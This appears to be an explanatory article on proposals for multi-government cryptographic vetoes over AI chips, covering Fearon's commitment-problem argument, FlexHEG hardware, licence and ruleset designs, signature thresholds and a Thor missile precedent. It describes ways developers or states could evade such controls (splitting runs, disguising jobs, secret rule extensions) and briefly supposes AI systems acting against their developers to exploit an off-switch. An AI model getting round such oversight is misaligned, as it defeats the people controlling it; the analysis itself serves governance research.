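# Shared keys over AI chips: giving several states a veto on large training runs

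## What a shared veto over AI chips is meant to do

A shared veto over AI chips is a proposed form of arms control. The specialised chips that companies use to build the most capable AI systems would run certain large jobs only after several governments had approved them. Each government would approve a job cryptographically, and the chip would check the approvals. Researchers in AI policy and hardware security have sketched the arrangement in papers from 2024 onwards. One of its main purposes is to stop the country that leads in AI from getting so far ahead that nobody could later hold it to its promises.

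Suppose such a treaty is in force, and a company in the leading country wants to train a model much larger than any before it. The company owns the data centre, but every chip in it has a lock that allows a job of this size only after two foreign governments have signed. One signs within the week. The other asks what the model is for and requests access to it once training ends. Until it signs, the chips can run smaller jobs, but neither the company nor its own government can start the large one.

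### Why the leader's word is not enough

The other governments may need a lock because they can't rely on the leader's promise to share the benefits. The best-known argument for this comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon noted that war destroys things both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. Rational governments fight anyway, he argued, for essentially two reasons. They may hide or misstate how strong and determined they are, or they may see which bargain would suit them both but be unable to trust each other to keep it. The second reason is called a commitment problem. A rising state can promise to be generous later, but by then it will be strong enough to break the promise, and no court or police force stands above states to enforce it.

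Fearon's model shows how steep the rise has to be. Two states divide a stake worth 1 in every period. The rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts what is left or fights. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole stake from then on. The rising state would win with probability p₁ today and with a higher probability p₂ from the next period onward. War costs the declining state c, and both states count the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. From the second period the rising state will demand p₂ + c(1 − δ), the most it can take without provoking a fight. All it can do to buy peace today is to give up its whole share today. The declining state still does better by attacking at once if

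δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose the rising state has an even chance of winning a war now (p₁ = 0.5) and a nine in ten chance later (p₂ = 0.9). The discount factor is δ = 0.9 and the cost of fighting is c = 0.5. War now is worth 4.5 to the declining state, which is half of a stream worth 10, minus the cost of fighting. Peace gives it 1 today and 0.05 in each later period, which is worth 1.45 after discounting. The declining state therefore attacks, even though a permanent even split would leave both sides better off than war.

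In this account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, not an invasion, and neither side is greedy or misinformed. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. Russian leaders might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans to lower the risk of an attack by Germany and Austria, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon claims only that this logic made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

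*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state nears superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The shift in power could be unusually steep. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a lead in AI may speed up work on the next generation of AI, so that countries behind cannot catch up for as long as the growth lasts. Powell (2006) argued that the same mechanism drives Fearon's other cases, including bargains over things that affect future bargaining power. A very large training run could well be one of these.

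Fearon also saw a way to avoid war. A rising state may gain by limiting its new strength, or giving some of it away, before the others decide whether to attack. European powers did something like this when a state that had won territory let its rivals take compensating gains. A shared veto applies the idea to computing. In the invented example, suppose the odds cannot move from 0.5 unless the other side agrees. The rising state can then demand no more than 0.55 a period, and the declining state gets 4.5 from peace, as much as from war. The rising state gets 5.5, against 5 less its own costs if they fight now. It would get over 8 by rising unhindered, so the veto appeals to a rising state only if it believes that others would really act to stop it.

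The argument works because the other governments hold their keys before the leader pulls ahead, so they don't have to rely on its goodwill afterwards. It assumes that the leader's new strength will come from using chips that the lock covers, and that the lock will hold as the leader's technology improves. Neither assumption is safe. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state able to make its own chips could leave such a scheme by making chips without locks, though they expect this to be gradual enough to give others a chance to react. If they are right, the keys provide warning time, which is valuable but falls short of permanent restraint.

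### Training runs, keys and signatures

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains it further. It repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the output fits the training data or scores well on set tasks. Engineers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP here means the total number of operations, not the number per second. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Training at GPT-4's scale takes thousands of chips working at once. Meta's Llama 3, by Belfield's figures, took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A lock on chips can therefore limit training at this scale even if a few chips escape it.

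Firmware is the low-level software, stored on a device, that starts it up and controls how it behaves. Anyone who can replace a chip's firmware can usually change what the chip will run, so any lock has to control who can replace the firmware.

That control rests on pairs of keys, each a very large number. The owner keeps the private key secret but can give the public key to anyone, because working out the private key from the public one would take an ordinary computer impossibly long. To sign a message, the owner feeds it and the private key into a formula that produces a short string of digits called a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since. This shows who approved the message but does not keep its contents secret.

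In a shared veto, the chip would carry the public keys of several keyholders, the states or blocs whose approval counts. A message might authorize a developer to use certain chips for up to a set number of FLOP before a set date. Each keyholder that agrees signs the message, and the chip counts the valid signatures. Any one keyholder can block the run if all of them must sign, but if four out of five signatures are enough, two keyholders must refuse to block it.

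Much of this technology is routine. Nvidia's H100 already checks that its firmware carries a valid signature before it starts, as Ansari notes in a survey of the field, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). One published design for a signature check uses about 40,000 transistors on a chip that has 80 billion. The hard part is stopping the chip's owner, who may be a government with good laboratories and plenty of time, from bypassing the check.

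### How it differs from other controls on chips

A lock with a single keyholder is a kill switch. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes one called remote enforcement, in which a chip holds a digital licence that a regulator renews from time to time. The chip slows down or stops if the licence runs out. If the United States alone held that switch over the chips it exports, it could restrain buyers abroad without restricting its own data centres. This is the reverse of what the problem Fearon describes requires, because the strongest party keeps the switch. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because it would give one holder more leverage than many states would accept.

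However, the machinery can be much the same in both cases. The simplest mutual veto that Aarne and Petrie consider gives each bloc a kill switch over much of the others' AI computing. A bloc would use it by declining to renew the chips' operating licences, which are signed messages that let a chip keep working for a limited time. They also describe a narrower veto, on training runs that push the frontier in some new way, which they think is harder to implement.

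Under verification, by contrast, inspectors or security hardware establish what the chips have done, other states learn of any breach, and they respond with sanctions or by dropping their own restraint. Aarne and Petrie stress that verification cannot physically prevent a violation, or even force the violator to keep reporting. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), adds that a breach involving sufficiently powerful AI might leave nobody able to punish the violator. The case for a lock depends heavily on that premise. If an advantage in AI takes years to turn into power over other states, those states have time to respond to a truthful report, and a system that only reports would be easier to build and much easier to negotiate. The case for a lock is strongest if a single training run could produce a decisive lead within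 months.

Export controls act earlier still, at the point of sale. A government decides which foreign buyers may have advanced chips, but has no technical control over the chips once they have left. The controls also bind only the buyers, not the country that imposes them. Belfield's version of multi-party approval is a form of export control, though it sounds like a shared veto. Chips would start a large run only once all parties had approved the workload, which Belfield likens to distributing a veto. But the approval requirement is part of a "Secure Chips Agreement" among the countries that make the chips, and is meant to make smuggled chips useless to whoever receives them. Belfield expects the agreement to continue keeping China from the cutting edge. The requirement could restrain the leading country in the agreement only if governments outside that country's control held some of the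 keys.

### How the proposal took shape

Sastry and colleagues described an early version of the idea in February 2024. Several parties would share control of a "start switch" for large training runs by casting digital votes and vetoes, and the chips would begin work only once all the parties had signed. The scheme could be domestic or international, and the signatories could include regulators or independent auditors. Their precedent was the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that needs more than one authorised person to open it. The comparison fits the mechanism better than the politics, because the people who open the lock normally answer to a single government.

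They also called their own proposal speculative and thought that only extreme scenarios might justify it. A veto makes it harder for one actor to take a reckless step alone, but it also gives great power to every party that can block a technical advance. Keyholders also have to know enough about a training run to judge it, so developers must disclose things they would rather keep secret.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, set the more demanding goal of making every major player confident that no other player has the technical means to break the agreed rules alone. Its flexHEG design puts a security processor beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant casing. An interim report by Petrie and colleagues, from the same month, specified that this processor would accept new firmware only with signatures from k of n authorised parties.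 This moved the veto from individual jobs to the rules, which the governments would sign. If a keyholder refused to sign, the existing rules would stay in force, whereas under a start switch the same refusal would leave the chips idle.

Three longer reports followed in April 2025, commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), returns to the start switch as an option if milder measures fail. The devices could then require several states' approval for large new training runs. The second report covers engineering. In the third, Aarne and Petrie tie the veto to the balance of power. They do not expect states to use it often, but they think a country that is falling behind could use it as leverage to press the leader to slow down or share its technology, much as the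 second government does in the example of the company waiting for a signature. They compare the result to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects, and consider the veto less likely to escalate.

In the third report, Aarne and Petrie also think that chip registries and human inspections would probably remain necessary, at least at first, because nobody can assume that the casing will withstand an owner with unrestricted access to it. The memo had suggested that locks this good would remove the need for both.

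Hardware development has lagged behind the papers. According to the memo, a concerted effort could produce compelling FlexHEG prototypes by the end of 2025. The interim report mentioned work on a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, which its builders did not intend to meet the full security requirements. Such a device can test the security processor, but not a system in which rival governments hold the keys.

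In an April 2026 survey, Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale, based on the most advanced publicly documented version of each. Export controls are rated deployable now, while off-switches built into the chip and FlexHEG's system for verifying claims need research and development. Multi-party control of training runs gets the lowest rating, "speculative", which Ansari reserves for concepts without a clear route to implementation. Ansari reports that no prototype exists. The cryptography is ordinary, so the rating seems to reflect the combination more than its parts. Ansari's list of open questions supports this reading: how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory does not answer, who chooses the signatories, and how much the approvals would delay the start of a run.

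## Choosing what needs approval

A treaty that gives several governments keys must also specify which actions need their approval. It could require approval to operate any AI chip, to carry out an individual training run, to release a new model to many users, or only to change the rules stored on the chips. This choice largely determines how much the keyholders must learn about other people's work and how much harm they do by refusing approval.

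### Licences to operate at all

The bluntest option is an operating licence, which keyholders would renew for every chip each day, month or quarter, or let lapse to stop the chips. Petrie and colleagues note that sending an order to stop would be less reliable, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the order.

When a chip requires a licence for everything it runs, keyholders need little information beyond a list of chips and their owners. The chip does not have to distinguish AI training from a weather simulation. The system also leaves few gaps, because disguising a job does not avoid the need for a licence.

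A refusal stops all work on the chips, not just the training run in question. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, including what it used to serve its customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If the split inside the leading country is anything like this, a general refusal would fall heavily on businesses and public services that train no frontier models. The leading country would know that this is a very large threat to make over one training run. Keyholders could instead withhold licences from a single data centre, but then they would have to find out what each data centre is doing, and the developer might move the job to another.

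### Approval for single training runs

Aarne and Petrie's narrower veto, on novel frontier runs, would be harder to implement, partly because no instrument measures novelty. Security hardware can count operations, so the trigger would probably be a FLOP threshold, though that is an imperfect stand-in. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say only that the size of a pre-training run, the long first stage of training, is sometimes a proxy for risk. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer a FLOP threshold because it is objective and applies before a dangerous model exists. They also expect better training methods to make any fixed threshold obsolete, so they want a panel of experts to revise it regularly.

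Counting the FLOP in a training run takes some care, since thousands of chips contribute to it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the engineering volume of the FlexHEG series, sketches a method in which the security hardware beside each chip keeps a list of every chip whose results have fed into that chip's own, with the FLOP each has performed. When a chip sends data, the list goes with it. The receiving hardware adds any new entries to its own list, and where both lists include the same chip, it keeps the higher FLOP count.

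The list has to record each chip's operations separately, because a single running total can count the same operations twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a running total, the first chip would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the true figure is 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

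A count of operations does not show whether a job is training at all. *Technical Options* compares four ways to find out:

- Developers keep detailed logs and snapshots of the chips' memory for auditors. This is fairly simple to build, but it exposes trade secrets and takes up skilled engineers' time.
- Software classifies jobs from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy at recognising AI training on cooperative cloud systems, but found no systematic tests against owners who disguise their jobs.
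- Developers declare each operation, and the security processor recomputes random samples to check. The details can stay private, but the method needs a lot of research first.
- The chip accepts work only through approved software, which leaves some forbidden jobs impossible to write. Developers would have to change how they work.

The benefit of this effort is that a refusal stops only the run in question. Existing services and smaller runs continue. But the keyholders now need to know the developer, the size of the run and the chips involved, and they will probably want to know what the model is for.

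### Approval for deployments and for rules

Aarne and Petrie also mention a veto on new, scaled-up deployments, in which a developer runs an existing model on many more chips. Keyholders would need to know which model it is, how widely the developer plans to run it and what safeguards it has. If they refuse, the public would not get the new service but would keep the existing ones.

By then, however, the model exists, and its developer can use it in-house on a smaller scale. The veto also fails if the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, reach chips without locks. Petrie and colleagues suggest that locked chips could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can read them. But a later survey, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), rated twenty ways to govern models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, a category that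 would include a country leading in AI.

Approving changes to the ruleset intrudes least on developers, because keyholders read the proposed rule and never see anyone's jobs. If they refuse, the old rules stay in force, and any training run those rules allow can still go ahead. The effect of a veto therefore depends on the starting rules. If these forbid large runs, every exception needs an update, and each keyholder with a veto can hold the leader back. If they are permissive, the leader can veto any tightening. Aarne and Petrie describe a restrictive start in which the rules ban all jobs above a moderate number of FLOP and the keyholders add exceptions over time. They think a serious AI incident might bring this about.

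Rules also need an expiry date, or owners could decline to install new ones. But if a version lasts three months and the keyholders cannot agree on the next, every chip locks down, so refusing to sign a new rule can block all computing on the chips. Aarne and Petrie would avoid this by requiring fewer signatures to extend the old version than to approve a new one. *Technical Options* points out that long periods also delay enforcement, because owners who need a new licence only every three months can ignore a new rule for that long.

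### How many chances to refuse

The length of a licence also decides how often keyholders can intervene in a run. Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run as of July 2026. An H100 can perform just under 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, meaning that it stores each number in 16 binary digits. If training uses 40% of that capacity, one chip performs about 3.42 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. With 100,000 chips the run takes

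5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 3.42 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 146 days

Daily licences would give the keyholders 146 chances to refuse. A single approval at the start gives them one.

Newer chips shorten the run. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists Nvidia's figures for its Rubin chip: 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at 8-bit, which is less exact. The table is based on the same 40% assumption, which may be too high for 8-bit training, and on the first licence starting when the run does.

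| 100,000 chips | Length of run | Daily licences | 30-day licences | 90-day licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 146 days | 146 | 5 | 2 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 36 days | 36 | 2 | 1 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 8 days | 8 | 1 | 1 |

With 90-day licences, a developer using Rubin chips could complete the run under a single licence. If a treaty fixed the licence period in days, larger runs would fit within one licence as chips improve or data centres grow.

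The keyholders could instead license an amount of computation. Ten instalments of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would require ten decisions, whatever the chip. Faster chips would still shorten the time between decisions, from about two weeks on the H100s to less than a day on Rubin chips at 8-bit precision, and few governments could review a training run in a day.

A late refusal also achieves less than an early one, because by day 140 of the H100 run, the developer has a saved model with about 96% of its planned training. Repeated approval is most useful if the keyholders learn something during the run, for example from tests of the half-trained model.

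### What stays possible without approval

A baseline ruleset is a short list of uses that a chip still permits after its licence or full ruleset expires, which limits what a refusal can block. Petrie and colleagues propose two kinds of permitted use. Any job could run on a small enough cluster, or group of linked chips, if the security hardware can confirm the cluster's size and its slow connection to the outside. Certain larger jobs, such as running a particular model with its safeguards on or a common scientific simulation, would also stay permitted permanently once the authorities had signed them.

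Aarne and Petrie liken the baseline to a bill of rights. It would let keyholders refuse a licence without switching off services that people already rely on. That probably makes the threat of refusal more believable, but it also puts less pressure on the leader. But nobody can easily withdraw a permission meant to be irrevocable. If researchers find a flaw in the baseline, or discover years later that an approved model is dangerous, the fix depends on the owners' cooperation. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware.

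Another proposal is to separate chips for research and development from chips for deployment. The veto would cover the research chips, while deployment chips would run under baseline restrictions that rule out research. A keyholder could then halt frontier development without interrupting most everyday uses.

The scheme depends on keeping deployment chips from training, and Scher and Thiergart describe one way to do it. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text answers, but the updates that chips exchange during a large training run would be too big for it. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the developer's code.

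### What a veto on training alone misses

States might well settle for a treaty that requires approval only for large training runs, since that disturbs other users least, but the leader would still have several ways to advance.

A developer could try to avoid the approval requirement by presenting a long run as several shorter ones. If chips halt at 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer could save the half-trained model, load it again as if it were new data, and restart the count from zero. *Technical Options* would require that outside data either pass an audit or be provably old, with a digital fingerprint recorded months earlier. By the report's calculation, a three-month wait would mean that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP took ten restarts and at least 30 months. This would slow a cheat considerably, but it would also delay honest developers whose new data has not passed an audit. A developer could also spread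 a run over many small sites with some loss of efficiency, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), so the rules have to cover small clusters too.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, is a harder case because it needs far less computation. One proposal that Rahman discusses sets a lower limit for it than for pre-training, 10²³ FLOP instead of 10²⁴. If the weights have left the locked chips, their owner can fine-tune them elsewhere or merge them with another model's. Petrie and colleagues doubt that this would improve the model more than about ten times as much training computation would, and they would set the thresholds with a margin for it.

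Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from use. The model attempts many tasks, and training then strengthens whatever led to success. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which on the chip looks like answering users. A rule that counted only the computation used to adjust the weights would leave out the attempts. The itemised list captures more because it follows all computation that feeds into a result, but *Technical Options* says the list may omit failed attempts that a chip never passes on.

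Developers can also shift computation from training to inference, the running of a finished model. A model that makes many attempts at a problem, or reasons at length, can do things that would otherwise take more training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately may take only 10²⁴ FLOP in one that works this way. None of the American, European and British threshold schemes Ansari compares imposes obligations on inference.

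The most serious gap in a shared veto over training is inference used for AI research. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state with more chips could run more AI research assistants, use them to improve its training methods, and so build better assistants without exceeding any cap on training. It could also run many training experiments under the cap. Lee calculated that one data centre could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month, each far below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, 2025). Aarne and Petrie propose capping each state's total data-centre computing, which would require tracking chips but not locking them. Operating licences would also cover this research, but withholding one would stop all other work on the chips too.

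### Why a chip cannot judge purpose

A rule based only on the computation cannot forbid inference for AI research and allow the rest, because the computation does not show what an answer is for. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for security flaws in a computer system. A defender who wants to repair the system and an attacker who wants to break in can submit the same code to the same model with the same question. The chip performs the same computation and returns the same answer, so the rule must allow both uses or block both. Nor can it distinguish writing software for a shop from writing software for an AI laboratory.

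Rules can work where the computations differ, for instance in the size of a run or the use of certain biological data. For anything else, someone outside the chip has to supply the context. Aarne and Petrie point out that a trusted third party could do this, but would gain considerable power over users. Keyholders who approve a training run are in a similar position. They can ask the developer what the model is for, but the developer can use the finished weights for something else.

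## Choosing who signs and how many must agree

A keyholder objects by not signing, and how many must do so before the chips stop depends on how many signatures the chip requires.

Petrie and colleagues write that an operating licence could require a signature from any one of several governments, from a majority of them, or from all of them. If all must sign, any one government can stop the chips by refusing, but if one signature is enough, the chips stop only when every government refuses.

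Suppose the United States, China and the European Union each hold a key, and an American company wants to start a very large training run. If all three must sign, China can prevent the run. If one signature is enough, the American government can sign and the run starts. The one-signature rule does not restrain a country that leads in AI, but it protects chip owners well, because no foreign government could shut down an American hospital's chips while Washington was willing to sign.

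Aarne and Petrie propose both rules in the same report. Their mutual veto would let each bloc disable much of the others' AI computing. They also suggest a safeguard against abuse, in which chips accept a licence from any one of a set of major states, so that disabling anybody's chips would take a consensus. A single kind of licence cannot support both rules, but if the chips can distinguish large training runs from other work, a treaty could require one signature for everyday use and all the signatures for the largest runs.

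The one-signature rule is also the weakest against theft, because a thief needs only the worst-guarded key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys, so that no single theft defeats the lock.

### From unanimity to majorities

Most of the possible rules lie between these extremes. Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n keyholders can approve. If m keyholders refuse, n − m are left to sign, and the approval fails when n − m is smaller than k. The smallest group that can block therefore has

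n − k + 1

members. Aarne and Petrie give n − k as the number of votes a state needs to block alone, which is one too few. Under a 4-of-5 rule their formula gives 1, but after one refusal there are still four keyholders left to sign.

| Rule | Keyholders | Refusals needed to block | Can the others overrule one objector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | United States, China, EU | 1 | No |
| 2-of-3 | United States, China, EU | 2 | Yes |
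| 4-of-5 | The same three, India, Japan | 2 | Yes, if all four agree |

Under the 3-of-3 rule, China can stop an American run alone, but under 2-of-3 it also needs the European Union to refuse. If the Europeans are content to let their American ally lead, the 2-of-3 rule gives China no protection in the case it is worried about.

A majority can also approve rules that harm the state it outvotes. Under 2-of-3, China and the European Union could approve a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly in the United States. Aarne and Petrie think political disagreements, or a wish to force the leader to share its technology, might motivate such collusion. They see no clear mechanism that would keep the rules neutral. Under 4-of-5, all four other keyholders would have to agree, which is harder to arrange, but if they did, the United States still could not stop them.

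For this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on vetoes of their own. One way to provide them is to give some states more votes than others. Suppose the United States and China have two votes each, the European Union, India and Japan have one each, and approval requires six of the seven votes. Two votes are then enough to block approval, so the United States or China can block it alone, as can any two of the others together.

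Aarne and Petrie also see a case for letting a supermajority overrule a single state, because this could counter a concentration of power. States might accept such a rule if they did not know which of them it would be used against, but a country that already leads in AI can probably guess that it would be the target.

A unanimity rule also lets a communications failure have the same effect as a refusal, because the chip receives no signature in either case. Ansari lists this problem as unsolved. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the other four keyholders can still sign when one is out of reach. Petrie suggests making licences last long enough, perhaps a few days, for people to restore contact by satellite or carry the messages on a storage device. Counting silence as consent would be simpler, but it would let anyone obtain a keyholder's consent by cutting off its communications until the deadline passed.

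### Whose view of the risk prevails

Requiring unanimity favours the status quo, because any keyholder can block a change. The keyholder least worried about AI can block a new restriction, and Aarne and Petrie conclude that the most risk-tolerant approver largely determines how much risk the whole system accepts. The opposite holds when keyholders vote on a training run, since the most worried one can stop it.

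Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any one of several agents can launch an initiative alone. Even if all of them care only about the common good, the initiative goes ahead more often than is optimal, because the most optimistic agent decides. If every agent has a veto, it goes ahead too rarely, since the decision then rests with the most pessimistic agent.

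To estimate the size of both errors, suppose five keyholders judge each run honestly and independently, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong.

| Signatures needed | Chance that a dangerous run goes ahead | Chance that a safe run is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring five signatures instead of four stops about one more dangerous run in every 2,200, and blocks another 33 safe runs in every 100. If safe and dangerous runs were equally common, the fifth signature would be worth requiring only if a dangerous run did over 700 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Real governments would probably judge less well than these figures assume. They often rely on the same evidence and so make the same mistakes, and some would refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

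Better judgement is therefore a weak argument for unanimity, unless the danger is extreme. The commitment problem is a stronger argument, because a state that fears being left behind gains little from a veto that others can override.

### Rules that expire

Aarne and Petrie outline a basic configuration for rules stored on the chips. The approvers are major states or groups of states, whose public keys go into each device during assembly. All of them must sign a new ruleset. Each ruleset has an expiry date, for example three months ahead, which the device checks against its own clock. A smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current ruleset.

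Instead of letting rules expire, a treaty could require owners to prove which version of the rules their chips are running, but this leaves two ways to cheat. If chips can return to an earlier version, an owner can show inspectors the new rules and then go back to the old ones. If they can't, a state can delay its update until every other state has updated, and is then the only one still able to do what the new rules forbid. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first rulesets might expire after only a month so that engineers can fix bugs quickly. Later ones could last longer, unless AI began to change so fast that the rules needed frequent revision.

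Without extensions, the United States could threaten to lock down every chip by refusing to sign the next ruleset, and demand concessions for signing. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state has secretly learned to bypass the locks on its own chips. It could refuse to sign, let its rivals' chips shut down, and keep running its own.

If two of the three approvers can extend the old rules, China and the European Union can keep the chips running for another three months while negotiations continue. This removes the threat of a lockdown, but a state that has broken its own locks may be satisfied with the extension, because the old rules would still bind everyone else and that state could veto any change to them.

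Extensions also allow a new kind of cheating. Suppose a single signature is enough to extend. All three governments publicly sign a stricter ruleset, but one of them also secretly signs an extension of the old rules and loads it onto chips in a hidden data centre. The extension is valid, and nothing on those chips shows that stricter rules exist.

Requiring more signatures to extend the rules makes a secret extension harder but hostage-taking easier. If an extension needs e of the n approvers, a secret one takes e conspirators, while n − e + 1 approvers can block an honest one by refusing to sign. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount.

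| Approvers | Signatures needed to extend | Conspirators for a secret extension | Refusals that prevent an extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With an odd number of approvers, a simple majority makes both attacks equally hard. But with three approvers, any two could still threaten the third with a lockdown. Five approvers would make both attacks harder, though agreeing on new rules would take longer.

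Aarne and Petrie suggest two other remedies for secret extensions. Chips could prove remotely which ruleset they are running, with protection against reverting to an older one. A state could still claim that some chips could not report because they had been lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver could keep its private key inside a security processor that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign two versions for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

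Secret extensions are hard to rule out, partly because, as *Technical Options* points out, proving that nobody signed one would probably take evidence from every device holding the private key. If a secret extension leaked, though, its signatures would prove which governments had signed it.

### Rules that can only loosen

Under a ratchet, later versions of the rules may permit more than earlier ones, but never less. Aarne and Petrie note that voluntary updates have nearly this effect, because owners will install only the versions that give them more freedom. The rules need no expiry date, so nobody can threaten a lockdown by refusing to renew them. Owners also don't need to fear a later rule that makes their chips report to a foreign government.

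The drawback is that nobody can force owners to repair a flaw or accept a new restriction. If the first ruleset is permissive, a ratchet prevents any response to dangers discovered later. A ratchet suits a shared veto rather well when the first ruleset forbids large runs, because a deadlock leaves the limit in place. But the keyholders could not lower the limit if better training methods made smaller runs dangerous.

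Aarne and Petrie would also like to forbid future rules that favour or harm particular states. Such a ban might make a majority rule acceptable to a state without a veto, but they find the principle hard to define precisely enough for a chip to apply.

### States without a key of their own

Every additional veto slows agreement, which is a reason to have few keyholders. Aarne and Petrie assume the keyholders will be a small group of powerful states or blocs. They recognise that smaller states may then have little reason to cooperate, and suggest letting those states share one key as a bloc.

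The bloc would need its own voting rule, which engineers could build in by splitting the key among its members. Suppose 20 small states share a key and 11 must agree before the bloc signs. If the treaty requires a signature from every key, any ten of those states can block a new rule for the whole world. A great power that wanted to stop a rule without refusing openly might try to win over ten of them.

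Belfield's export agreement would need only a few countries that make advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to participate actively. Belfield concedes that critics could call it unfair because it would allow some states a dangerous capability and deny it to others, a criticism they also make of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips, could resent the limits. A shared veto with only three or four keys would invite the same complaint of unfairness.

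### Abuse of the power to disable

Keyholders can abuse licences more easily than rules. A ruleset normally applies to every chip, so a government that wants to harm one company must find a rule that happens to affect that company. A licence can cover only certain chips, and a keyholder can withhold it for any reason.

A government may also gain a veto without holding a key. Some designs require a chip to confirm its location by exchanging signals with a nearby landmark server. Whoever runs the server could then shut down a particular chip by not answering its signals. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the signals anonymous and letting chips accept landmark servers run by several states.

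Legal safeguards could help within a country. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends judicial review, public reports and independent inspectors inside the regulator, and would exclude consumer devices as far as possible. Aarne and Petrie add that states could write limits on the system's purpose into national law or even their constitutions. None of this would help a company if a foreign keyholder refused to sign, because no court could order it to do so.

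*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also warns that criminals, or AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, might exploit a remote off-switch. If every keyholder had to agree, an attacker could stop the chips by knocking out just one keyholder's signing system. Requiring several countries to agree before anyone can disable a chip would guard against this, but Ansari found no detailed design for such an arrangement.

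### The Thor missiles, 1958–63

Britain and the United States once each had a veto over the use of some nuclear weapons. Under an agreement signed on 22 February 1958, the United States would supply Thor missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union from British bases. Both governments had to agree to any launch, which was in effect a 2-of-2 rule. By April 1960 the rule covered 60 missiles.

The Royal Air Force operated the missiles, while American officers had custody of the warheads. Each government sent its orders through its own chain of command, and the Federation of American Scientists lists receiving and initiating American orders to release the warheads among the American detachment's duties. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) explains that the British key was needed to start the launch sequence and the American key to arm the warhead, so a missile launched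 without the American key could at most deliver an unarmed warhead.

Early plans gave the Americans a stronger safeguard than a key by keeping the warheads in storage. Making the missiles ready would then take 24 to 57 hours, depending on the site, compared with 15 minutes if the warheads were already fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 it was decided to fit the warheads permanently. Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, was warned that possession of one firing key would then be the only real American control.

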